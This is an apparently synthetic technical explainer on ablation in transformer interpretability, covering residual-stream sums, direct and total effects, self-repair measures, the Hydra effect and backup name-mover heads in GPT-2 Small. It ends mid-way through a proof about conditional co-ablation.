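# Redundancy and distributed storage in transformer layers: what ablation can and cannot show

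## How a transformer layer contributes to an answer, and what it means to ablate one

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. It does this in a series of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 96 in GPT-3. To find out what one layer does, researchers often use ablation, which means disabling the layer and running the model again on the same text.

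A model often gives the same answer after one of its layers is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ran ablations on a set of factual prompts that includes "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". A capable model continues this prompt with "baseball", and may well still do so with one layer disabled. That result alone doesn't show whether the layer held nothing about Wagner or whether several layers store the fact, so that losing one copy does no harm. The layer may also have contributed a good deal to an answer that was strong enough without it, or later layers may have responded to the missing output by producing something they otherwise would not have. Whether a component matters to an answer, whether another component can do its work, and whether it stores the knowledge behind the answer are separate questions. Distinguishing them requires knowing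 how a layer's output reaches the answer.

### From tokens to the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer adds its output to this stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Researchers say a layer "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it and "reads from" the stream when it computes from it. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

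Each layer has two parts. The first is an attention layer, a set of heads that run in parallel. They are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to its own position and to every earlier one. It applies a linear transformation that picks out a small part of the stream at each of these positions, then takes the weighted average of the results. It transforms this average once more and adds it to the stream at its own position. In the Wagner prompt, the last token is "of". Its embedding contains nothing about Wagner, so the information that turns the prediction towards baseball must arrive through at least one head.

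An attention layer's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each head. Elhage and colleagues showed this by splitting the layer's output matrix into one block per head. Standard descriptions obscure the sum because they stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by the whole matrix. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a researcher who wants to ablate a single head has to replace its result before the output matrix multiplies it. After that multiplication, every entry of the vector mixes contributions from all the heads, so setting a slice of it to zero does not remove any particular head.

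The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) breaks it down into units, which most researchers call neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector of input weights, which determines how strongly the current stream activates it, and a fixed output vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. The MLP layer's input usually includes what the attention layer just before it added to the stream. In the Pythia models, which are often used in interpretability research, the two layers run in parallel on the same input, so the MLP layer's output cannot depend on the output of the attention layer beside it.

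### The answer as a sum

Because layers only add, the final vector at the last position is a sum:

final vector = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here a₁ is the output of the first attention layer, m₁ is the output of the first MLP layer, and n is the number of layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. We can divide the sum as finely as we like.

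Two steps turn the final vector into scores. First a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its own size (in the common variant called RMSNorm, the square root of the average squared entry) and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Then the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, converts the result into one number per token. These numbers are the logits, and a last function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. Let s be the size that the normalisation divides by, and u the column for "baseball" with the learned constants folded in. Then:

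logit of "baseball" = (embedding·u + a₁·u + m₁·u + … + aₙ·u + mₙ·u) / s

So each component contributes its own share of the logit. McGrath and colleagues note that the shares add up this simply only while s stays fixed. Because s depends on the whole vector, removing one component changes s, and with it the share of every other component.

The logit margin is the logit of the right answer minus that of a named rival, say "baseball" minus "tennis". It is more useful than a single logit, which means little on its own because adding 1 to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most. It cancels any effect a component has equally on both answers, such as raising the scores of all sports, and it is roughly proportional to what components add. Probabilities lack this proportionality, since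 a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Because the margin rises equally when the right answer's logit goes up and when the rival's goes down, Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits as well. When several tokens would count as right, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take the average logit of the right tokens minus the average of the wrong ones.

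The margin between the right answer and its rivals explains part of the opening puzzle. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "baseball" leads "tennis" by 4, and that one attention layer contributes 1.5 of that lead. Without that layer's contribution, the lead would be 2.5 and the model would still answer "baseball", even though the layer mattered and nothing compensated for its removal. A right answer after an ablation shows only that the margin over every rival stayed above zero.

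### Why the terms are not independent

Subtracting 1.5 from 4 assumes that all the other terms stay the same, but in a real run they change. Each later layer computes its output from the current stream, so removing layer 18's output changes what layer 19 and every layer after it compute. The rerun might give a margin of 3.4 instead of 2.5, in which case changes in later outputs, or in s, supplied the other 0.9. It might also give 1, if later layers depend on layer 18's output. The loss of 1.5 with everything else fixed is the layer's direct effect on the margin, and the loss in the actual rerun is its total effect.

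Elhage and colleagues wrote of the residual stream's "deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, argues that this linearity is of little use to researchers. Adding a vector to the stream at some layer does not simply add that vector to the final one, because later MLP layers and normalisation steps respond non-linearly and attention heads draw in different information from other positions. Even in a network without residual connections, the current vector can be written as a weighted sum of layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others. The objection seems right for ablation. The sum of terms in the residual stream is an exact account of one completed run, but it does not predict the result of a new run in which someone has changed a term.

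This account also assumes a single residual stream. The language model in *Motif 3* (2026) keeps four parallel residual streams at each position, and learned mappings mix them at every step. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues trained a smaller model of this type, and they point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. In such a model, an early layer's output passes through all the later mixing before it reaches the end, so the layer's term in the sum is no longer just the vector it added.

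### What goes in place of the missing output

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run with a value that lacks the information it usually carries. Even removing the output amounts to replacing it with a vector of zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines a total ablation as one that leaves the rest of the model unchanged and uses a replacement that is statistically independent of the prompt. It distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing introduces wrong information, which may cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may put the residual stream into a state that never occurred in training.

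Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This removes everything, including any constant part of the output that is unrelated to the fact in question but that later layers came to depend on during training. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes about its own use of the method, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, so spoofing is a real risk.

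Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some set of prompts. This keeps information that is constant across the set and removes information that varies, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The choice of set therefore determines what the ablation removes. An average over prompts that all ask for an athlete's sport will tend to keep the information that the answer is a sport but lose which athlete the prompt is about, while an average over general text should lose most of both. The average also may not resemble any real output.

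Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on another prompt, drawn at random from the set. This also keeps what the prompts have in common, and the replacement is a vector the component really produces, so McGrath and colleagues think this is probably the most principled choice. But the replacement also carries content specific to the other prompt. If that prompt was about a tennis player, the ablation may increase support for "tennis" as well as removing support for "baseball". Researchers therefore repeat the run with several replacement prompts and average the effects. Averaging the outputs first and running the model once can give a different result, because later layers respond non-linearly.

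Li and Janson propose a fourth replacement, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least harm. Over a set of prompts they look for the vector a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

a* = the a that minimises the average loss between (model with the component set to a) and (intact model)

The search for a* starts from the mean and uses gradient descent to adjust only the replacement vector, not the model's weights. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average than the best constant, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants. They argue that any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond what a* causes is therefore spoofing. The damage that remains under a* need not be pure deletion, though, because the component may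 have no entirely neutral value.

A fifth method, adding random noise, leaves some of the original information in place, and they class it as only a partial ablation.

For components with a single activation value, such as neurons, Ahmad and colleagues place all these replacements on one scale. They take a pair of prompts, one true statement and one false, that differ only in the relevant respect, and record the component's activation on each. On their scale, +1 is the component's own value, −1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. Copying in the partner's value always moves the activation to −1, while zero ablation and mean ablation move it to points that vary from prompt to prompt. An ablation therefore shifts the activation by some amount in some direction, and two researchers who ablate the same neuron with different replacement values may have shifted it by quite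 different amounts.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the output of, say, one MLP layer with the saved value, and observes how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the source prompt were instead an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would pick out parts of the model that deal with the language of the text, and could miss the parts that recall the city.

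Ablation and patching overlap. Resample ablation is mechanically a patch, and Miller and colleagues treat the two terms as interchangeable. Separating them by purpose is clearer, with ablation removing information and patching inserting particular information. Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt and a corrupted one, which has been altered so that the right answer changes. Copying activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean one tests whether the overwritten part was necessary for the original answer, and copying the other way tests whether that part is sufficient to restore it.

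These tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one component changes nothing because the other still works, so an experimenter who only corrupted one at a time would conclude that neither was involved. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back.

### Recovery without retraining

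The weights stay frozen in all of these procedures. When part of the margin returns after an ablation, it does so within the same forward pass, the single computation from the text to the logits. Later components apply the same functions as before to a changed stream, and some of their outputs shift in favour of the right answer. Rushing and Nanda, like others in the field, call this self-repair, although the definition does not require any part of the network to detect damage and mend it.

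Engineers also remove layers permanently, usually to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, and then train what remains. The shortened model may recover too, but for a different reason. Training changes its weights, and it may relearn from the new text what it lost with the layer. This recovery is evidence that the remaining layers can learn the ability, but it does not show whether they had it before the removal.

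## Measuring how much later layers recover

In the baseball example, removing an attention layer that contributed 1.5 to the lead reduced the lead by only 0.6 in the rerun, so changes elsewhere in the network made up for the other 0.9, or 60% of the layer's contribution. Researchers measure self-repair by doing this subtraction for many components and prompts. The resulting percentage can be misleading, especially for early layers.

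### Direct effect, total effect and the recovered fraction

Let c be a component's output on a prompt, c̃ the replacement value, and S the score of the answer. The direct effect D and the total effect T are both changes in S from the intact run:

D = S(c̃ replaces c, all other outputs stay as they were) − S(intact)

T = S(c̃ replaces c, later components react freely) − S(intact)

For a component that helps the answer, both numbers are normally negative. McGrath and colleagues took the definitions from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions. To get T, a researcher runs the ablated model and reads off the score. D doesn't require that run if the component sits at the last token position, because it follows from the sum that makes up the answer's logit. With s (the normalisation's divisor) and u (the answer's unembedding column) as before:

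D = (c̃ − c)·u / s

Here s keeps its value from the intact run.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution. In the symbols above:

self-repair = T − D

recovered fraction = 1 − T/D

They give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it removes that 0.5, so D is −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the recovered fraction is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%. The example assumes that the replacement contributes nothing to the correct token's logit, which is usually approximately true in resample ablation because the replacement comes from unrelated text. If the replacement contributed 0.1, D would be −0.4, and with the same fall of 0.2 the recovered fraction would be 50%.

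The score can be the logit margin, as in the baseball example, but both studies use the centred logit, which is the answer's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Centring removes any shift that affects all tokens equally, and it doesn't require choosing a competing token. However, the model can recover much of the centred logit without recovering any of its preference for the right answer over the closest competitor. If later layers respond to an ablation by raising the logits of "baseball" and "tennis" by the same amount, the centred logit of "baseball" goes up, but its lead over "tennis" stays the same.

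The following cases vary the example. Apart from the first, the numbers are invented.

| Case | Direct effect D | Total effect T | Self-repair T − D | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial recovery | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 60% |
| No reaction | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Overcorrection | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 120% |
| Downstream breakage | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −60% |
| Head that lowers the answer | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 60% |
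| Direct effect near zero | −0.01 | −0.2 | −0.19 | −1,900% |

In overcorrection, the logit ends up higher after the ablation than before it. Rushing and Nanda use "downstream breakage" for a loss larger than the direct effect, which happens when later components perform worse without the head. The same self-repair value of −0.3 also appears for a head that lowers the answer's logit, if later components undo part of the gain from removing it. Readers therefore need the sign of D to interpret a self-repair value.

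The fraction is useless when D is close to zero, because dividing by D turns a modest loss into an enormous number. This is common, since a head typically makes a large direct contribution on only a small share of tokens. These extreme values also distort averages. A token with 60% recovery and a token with −1,900% average to −920%. Summing the effects before dividing gives a more sensible recovery of 22%, since the logits fell by 0.4 in total against a direct loss of 0.51. In a larger sample, though, positive and negative direct effects would partly cancel in the denominator.

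To handle this, Rushing and Nanda concentrate on the 2% of tokens where a head has its largest direct effect, and in one analysis they also cap each token's percentage at 0 and 100. Capping hides overcorrection and breakage, and it makes the average ambiguous. An average of 30% could come from ten tokens with 30% recovery each, or from three with far more than full recovery and seven with none. Rushing and Nanda give a similar warning about their estimate of how much the final normalisation restores.

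The recovered fraction is also a net figure. If one later layer adds 0.3 to the logit in response to an ablation and another subtracts 0.3, the fraction is zero, just as it would be if neither layer had changed its output.

### The Hydra study

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that, on one narrow task, some heads in GPT-2 Small take over when others are removed. McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found the same behaviour while working on automated ablation. They expected the effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that need it. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

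Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers and followed the design of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements built to test methods for editing models. For each prompt, they ran the intact model and recorded how much each attention and MLP layer contributed, at the last token position, to the centred logit of the model's top-ranked token. They then used resample ablation on one layer at a time and recorded all the contributions again, averaging over 15 replacements for each ablation. With 64 attention and MLP layers to ablate, this makes about 77,000 combinations of prompt and layer.

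They call the summed reaction of the later layers the compensatory effect:

C = sum of changes in the direct contributions of later attention layers + sum of changes in the direct contributions of later MLP layers

When the ablated layer is an attention layer, the MLP layer with the same number counts as a later layer, because it comes after the attention layer in this model. C differs slightly from T − D because C has no term for the change in the final normalisation. T − D includes that change, since T comes from the actual output.

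In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than it had in the intact run. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less.

Across all prompts, the result depended on depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, although early layers contributed almost nothing to the logit directly. The last few layers showed little compensation because few layers remained to provide it. In the middle and moderately late layers, compensation closely followed the size of the loss. For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past 13, so later layers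 restored less than was lost. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, they estimate that the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The 92% measures how predictable compensation is from prompt to prompt, and could be just as high if later layers always restored only a tenth of the loss. The 70% is a slope that describes how much they restore. A slope is a safer summary than an average of percentages, because a prompt with almost no direct effect can produce an extreme percentage, such as −1,900%, that distorts the average. But the slope equals the fraction recovered only if the fitted line passes through zero. Otherwise, it shows how much extra compensation comes with each extra unit of loss.

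The study also found that direct and total effects correlate poorly in all but the late layers. This follows from such regular compensation. If later layers reliably restore most of every loss, the remaining total effect is small and mostly noise, so it no longer tracks the direct effect. Ranking layers by how much their ablation hurts may therefore put a layer near the bottom even though it contributes a great deal in the intact model.

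These figures come from one model answering one kind of question, with a whole layer ablated at the last position. The measured token was the one the model favoured before the ablation, whether or not it was right, although the model could complete the prompts correctly.

### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues did not determine how often the effect occurs outside factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested this on The Pile, the large and varied text collection used to train the Pythia models. They ablated one attention head at a time, a much smaller intervention than removing a layer, and measured the logit of the token that came next in the text. For Pythia-1B, they tested every head on a million tokens. They also tested GPT-2, Llama-7B and smaller Pythia models.

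For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head lowered the logit by less than the head had contributed, averaged over all tokens. This held even for heads in the last layer. Because of Pythia's parallel design, no head or MLP layer comes after those heads, so only the final normalisation can account for the difference there. On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a head that later components compensated for still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

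Averages hide how much recovery varies between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted direct effect against the change in the logit for four heads of Pythia-410M, on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads showed recovery on average, but recovery was almost zero on some tokens, and on others the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For the other two heads, the direct effect and the change in the logit showed no clear relation. One of these two made significant direct contributions, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may restore nearly all of them. They chose the four heads by hand, so the plots don't show how many heads behave this way.

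They conclude that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70% of any late head's direct effect", holds across the models. This looks very different from the tidy line at layer 23 in the Hydra study. The difference probably comes partly from the text used. CounterFact prompts all have the same form and stop just before a fact, while a million tokens of ordinary text include names, punctuation, code and the middles of words. McGrath and colleagues also averaged 15 replacements for each ablation, which reduces the noise from any single replacement.

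Recovery varies so much between prompts that a head's average recovery can't reliably correct an ablation result on a single prompt. If the average is 60%, dividing the loss on one prompt by 0.4 gives an estimate of the direct effect that could be far off, and could even have the wrong sign if the later components overcorrected. Measuring D on that prompt is easy and avoids the problem.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) makes the same comparison in Pythia, OPT and Llama, treating repair as the gap between the measured output and a baseline in which later components do not respond. The amount removed differed between the models, so the size of the gap can't show which model family compensates more.

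### What the fraction leaves out in early layers

These measurements all compare recovery with a component's direct effect, which is a poor measure of an early layer's importance. In the Wagner prompt, an early layer may help the model recognize that the question is about a sport, or that "Honus" and "Wagner" form one name. That information affects the answer only after later layers have used it, so the early layer can be essential to the answer "baseball" while adding almost nothing directly to its logit.

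At positions before the last, a layer's direct effect is exactly zero, because its output there reaches the answer only through later attention heads. For an MLP layer processing the token "Wagner", calculating the recovered fraction would therefore mean dividing by a direct effect of zero.

Even at the last position, the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose an early layer has a direct effect of −0.02 and a total effect of −2. The recovered fraction is −9,900%, which would suggest no compensation even if later layers had compensated for much of the loss. For example, the logit might have fallen by 5 if some later layers had not received the missing information by another route. The fraction does not measure that recovery.

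A more basic problem than the small denominator is that T − D combines self-repair with downstream breakage. McGrath and colleagues also define an indirect effect, the part of a change that reaches the output through later components. To measure it, a researcher leaves the ablated component's own output intact and gives the later components the outputs they would have had after the ablation. Because contributions to the logit add up, this indirect effect equals T − D as long as s stays fixed. It goes down when a later layer loses information it needs and up when a later layer makes up for the loss, so it measures only the net result of the two. Separating them would require a baseline for what later layers would have done with their input missing and no compensation, and no single run of the model provides one.

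When attention layer 18 is ablated, attention layer 20 raises its contribution and restores part of the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether it also restores the other information that layer 18 would have passed to later layers. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work. They also observe informally that two kinds of head don't seem to benefit from self-repair: previous-token heads, which copy information from one token to the next, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Previous-token heads in particular act mostly by passing information to later heads.

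Ahmad and colleagues argue that every compensating component discovered so far sits in a late layer because researchers have relied on direct effects. Reading a component's output through the unembedding matrix becomes less reliable the further the component is from the end of the model. The formula for D remains correct for early components, but they write information in a form that later layers have yet to convert into a preference for particular words. An early component that restored such information would barely register, and the shortage of known early compensators is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

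Total effects avoid the problem of the vanishing direct effect, but they can't show recovery by themselves. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports the loss of accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks after ablating one component in one layer. The two models, from the Qwen and Falcon families, combine attention with layers that need less compute. In the Falcon model, the largest loss came from the first state-space layer, a kind of layer that carries information along the text in a running summary. In the Qwen model, the largest loss came from attention layer 15 and the second largest from the first layer. Some early layers clearly matter in both models, but where removing a layer made little difference, accuracy alone can't show whether later layers compensated.

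### How far the loss of a layer spreads

A separate line of work measures how much later layers change when an earlier one is missing, whatever this does to the answer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this for models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They skipped one whole layer, attention and MLP together, and compared what each later layer added to the residual stream with what it had added in the intact run:

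relative change = length of (new contribution − old contribution) / length of old contribution

A value of 0 means the later layer added exactly the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the original contribution. The measure takes the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because some layers may matter only rarely. Most of the results come from ten maths word problems.

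In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less but affected the model's output probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers do important work on the prediction, mostly independently of one another. When they skipped layers only up to a certain token, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on the tokens after it, except for a few layers at the very top. The late layers seem to refine the current prediction without producing much that the model uses at later tokens.

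The relative change has no direction, so it can't measure recovery. A later layer that changes a lot may be compensating for the loss, or it may be producing worse output because its usual input is gone. Small values are easier to interpret because the measure takes the largest change found anywhere, so a small value means the later layer hardly reacted on any of the tokens tested.

This weak response in the second half may be compatible with the Hydra study, even though compensation there tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32. The models, prompts and interventions differ, since McGrath and colleagues left the MLP layer in place when they ablated an attention layer. The two measures can also give different results within a single run. A later layer's contribution might change by only a tenth of its length and still restore much of the lost logit if that change points in the direction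 of "baseball", because most of the original vector pointed in directions unrelated to "baseball". McGrath and colleagues also describe the layers as loosely coupled, with an ablation affecting only a small number of later ones. A few small changes in the direction of the answer would fit both sets of results, although nobody has confirmed this by applying both measures to the same runs.

The pattern has exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, each early layer seemed to add information without building on what the other early layers had gathered from previous tokens. From around layer 40, the later layers began to use all of this information. A researcher who skipped an early layer and checked only the next ten would wrongly conclude that nothing depended on the skipped layer. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied a similar test to protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead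 of words. Skipping early layers usually disturbed later computation more than skipping late ones, but in several of the models, skipping layers in one early stretch had little effect on the rest.

### Reading the answer after every layer

Another way to measure recovery is to decode an answer from the residual stream after each layer, both in the intact model and in one with a layer skipped. This gives two curves of performance against depth. Later layers have compensated for the loss if the curves separate at the skipped layer and meet again further on, but not if the gap persists to the end. The method also works for early layers, because it doesn't require the skipped layer to have a direct effect.

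Researchers can apply the model's own final decoding step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens. But this can miss information that is already present in a form the final step can't read. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) therefore trained a separate decoder for every layer and kept the rest of the model frozen. Their decoders performed well at much earlier layers than the original decoder did.

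They studied six tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take a table with labels on some rows and predict the labels of the remaining rows without any change to their weights. The main tests covered 49 classification datasets with two possible labels each. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

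When Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped an early layer, most models never regained the lost performance. When they skipped a middle or late layer, decoders just after the gap often did worse, but performance at later layers rose back towards that of the intact model. This recovery was clearest in TabPFN(v2). In the larger TabPFN(2.5), performance on some datasets fell sharply right after the skipped layer, but final performance was almost unchanged. TabICL and LimiX-2M were less affected than the other models by the loss of early layers. Both process the table more before it reaches the layers under test, so the first of those layers has less left to do. On tasks with numerical answers, models again mostly failed to recover from early losses, with LimiX-2M as the exception.

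They take the recovery as a sign that middle and late layers do overlapping work. Each of these layers improves the prediction a little, so when one is removed, the next may correct more, leaving the final prediction much the same. The intact model's curve flattens out well before the last layer, so the ablated model has layers left in which to catch up. No later layer makes up in this way for the loss of an early layer that puts the data into a form the others can use.

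Some of the dip and recovery could come from the decoders. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained them on the intact model, so a decoder placed just after a skipped layer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. It may perform badly even though the information is still there. Later layers would then only need to return the vectors to a form the decoders can read, which is easier than replacing lost information. A gap that persists at the final layer is firmer evidence, because it reflects the model's actual performance. But the size of the gap depends on the score used. Ranking performance can stay the same while the margins behind the ranking shrink, so the curves may meet before the model has recovered everything.

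It is also uncertain how far the result applies to language models. Tabular models are smaller, and they work out their answers from the table they are given. They are typically trained on synthetic tables, so they have no stored facts like "Honus Wagner played baseball" to lose. Rezaei Balef and colleagues report several differences between the two, including that tabular models are more sensitive to swapping the order of layers and depend less on the last layer in classification.

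*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) provides a partial counterpart for language. It tested how well two small language models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The study ablated heads that seemed to contribute to this and, for comparison, baseline heads, then measured performance from the representations at different layers. In the larger model, ablating the target heads caused a small but systematic loss on average across layers, though not at the best-performing layer. For heads in earlier layers, the effects of target and baseline ablation were indistinguishable by the final layers. Later layers may have restored what the target heads normally supply, but the same result would appear if ablating the baseline heads did just as much damage by that depth. This comparison therefore can't establish recovery without the intact model's performance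 at the same layers.

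## Finding the components that substitute for one another

Measuring recovery shows how much of a loss the rest of the network makes up for, but not which components do so. McGrath and colleagues identified attention layer 20 by comparing each later layer's direct contribution to the answer before and after they ablated layer 18. This comparison detects only components that contribute directly to the answer. To learn what would have happened without a suspected substitute, a researcher has to ablate it as well.

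### Single losses and joint losses

Suppose a model answers with a logit margin of 2, and the margin depends on two components, A and B. If either one is enough to produce it, removing A costs nothing because B still works, and removing B costs nothing because A does. Removing both costs the full 2. If the margin depends on both working together, removing A costs 2, removing B costs 2, and removing both also costs 2, because there is nothing more to lose. The interaction compares the joint loss with the sum of the single losses:

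interaction = loss without both − (loss without A + loss without B)

| How A and B produce the margin | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Each adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A positive interaction suggests that the components can replace each other. A researcher who ran only single ablations would conclude that neither component mattered in the first case, and would attribute the same margin of 2 to each of them in the second.

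The interaction also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 3, A and B each contribute 2 to that lead, and nothing else reacts to their removal. Removing one of them leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −1 and makes it wrong. The margin falls by 2 without A, 2 without B and 4 without both, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding losses in accuracy are 0, 0 and 100%, just as if either component had been enough. Yet neither replaced the other. The answer stayed right after a single removal because the original lead was larger than the contribution removed. A positive interaction in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of substitution than one in the margin.

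Testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three components can produce the margin, ablating one or two of them doesn't reduce it, and it falls only when all three are ablated. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers usually start with a few components they already suspect of substituting for one another.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 Small

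The best-known example comes from indirect object identification, the task on which Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that some heads take over from others. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Wang and colleagues found that earlier heads bring information about the repeated name to the last position, where three "name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and write that name to the residual stream. They also identified eight backup name-movers, which behave similarly when the first three are removed.

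Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured these heads again, separately and together. The intact model had an average margin of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Removing the three primary heads cut the margin by only 0.28. Removing them along with the backups cut it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. For random groups of the same size, the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum of the individual losses.

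Neither group shows a positive interaction on its own, so a joint ablation of the three name-movers would have missed the redundancy, which lies between the groups. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Consistent with this, removing one backup had an average effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.10 once all three primary heads were gone.

Direct effects differ greatly from these losses. In the intact model, the three primary heads contributed 2.52 to the margin directly, so later changes made up for nearly nine tenths of what was lost by removing them. After their removal, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. The eight known backups account for about half of the shift among the heads. Removing all eleven heads still left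 a margin of 1.27, so the known backups don't fully explain why the answer survives.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, searches for backups to a set of components that the researcher already knows. It takes each remaining head in turn and measures how much more its removal matters once the known set is gone:

score of a head = size of its effect with the known set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

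The effect is the change in all the model's logits, not just those of the two names. To measure its size, the method takes the average change, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives to each token, and calculates the weighted variance around that average:

size = average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the weighted average change. A change that raises all the logits equally therefore has a size of zero. The researcher doesn't need to specify the right answer, but because the formula squares the changes, the score doesn't show whether a head helps the right answer or works against it.

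If we used the loss in margin instead of this size, the score would be the interaction from the two-component example, with the known set as A and the candidate head as B. The candidate's effect after the known set is removed is the joint loss minus the loss from removing the known set alone. Subtracting the loss from removing the candidate alone then gives the interaction.

Gong and colleagues prove more generally that, when the known set has several members, the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the set, including those that appear only in groups of three or more. The method can therefore find a component that matters only when two others are missing, without testing every combination. However, it gives only the total, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel. With 141 candidates, the whole search in GPT-2 Small took 283 ablated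 evaluations of the prompts, plus the intact run.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can't always reveal a backup. Their proof uses a small artificial model. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Let b be the output of a backup, which is 1 normally and 0 after ablation. The answer's logit is

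logit = base + q + (1 − q)·b

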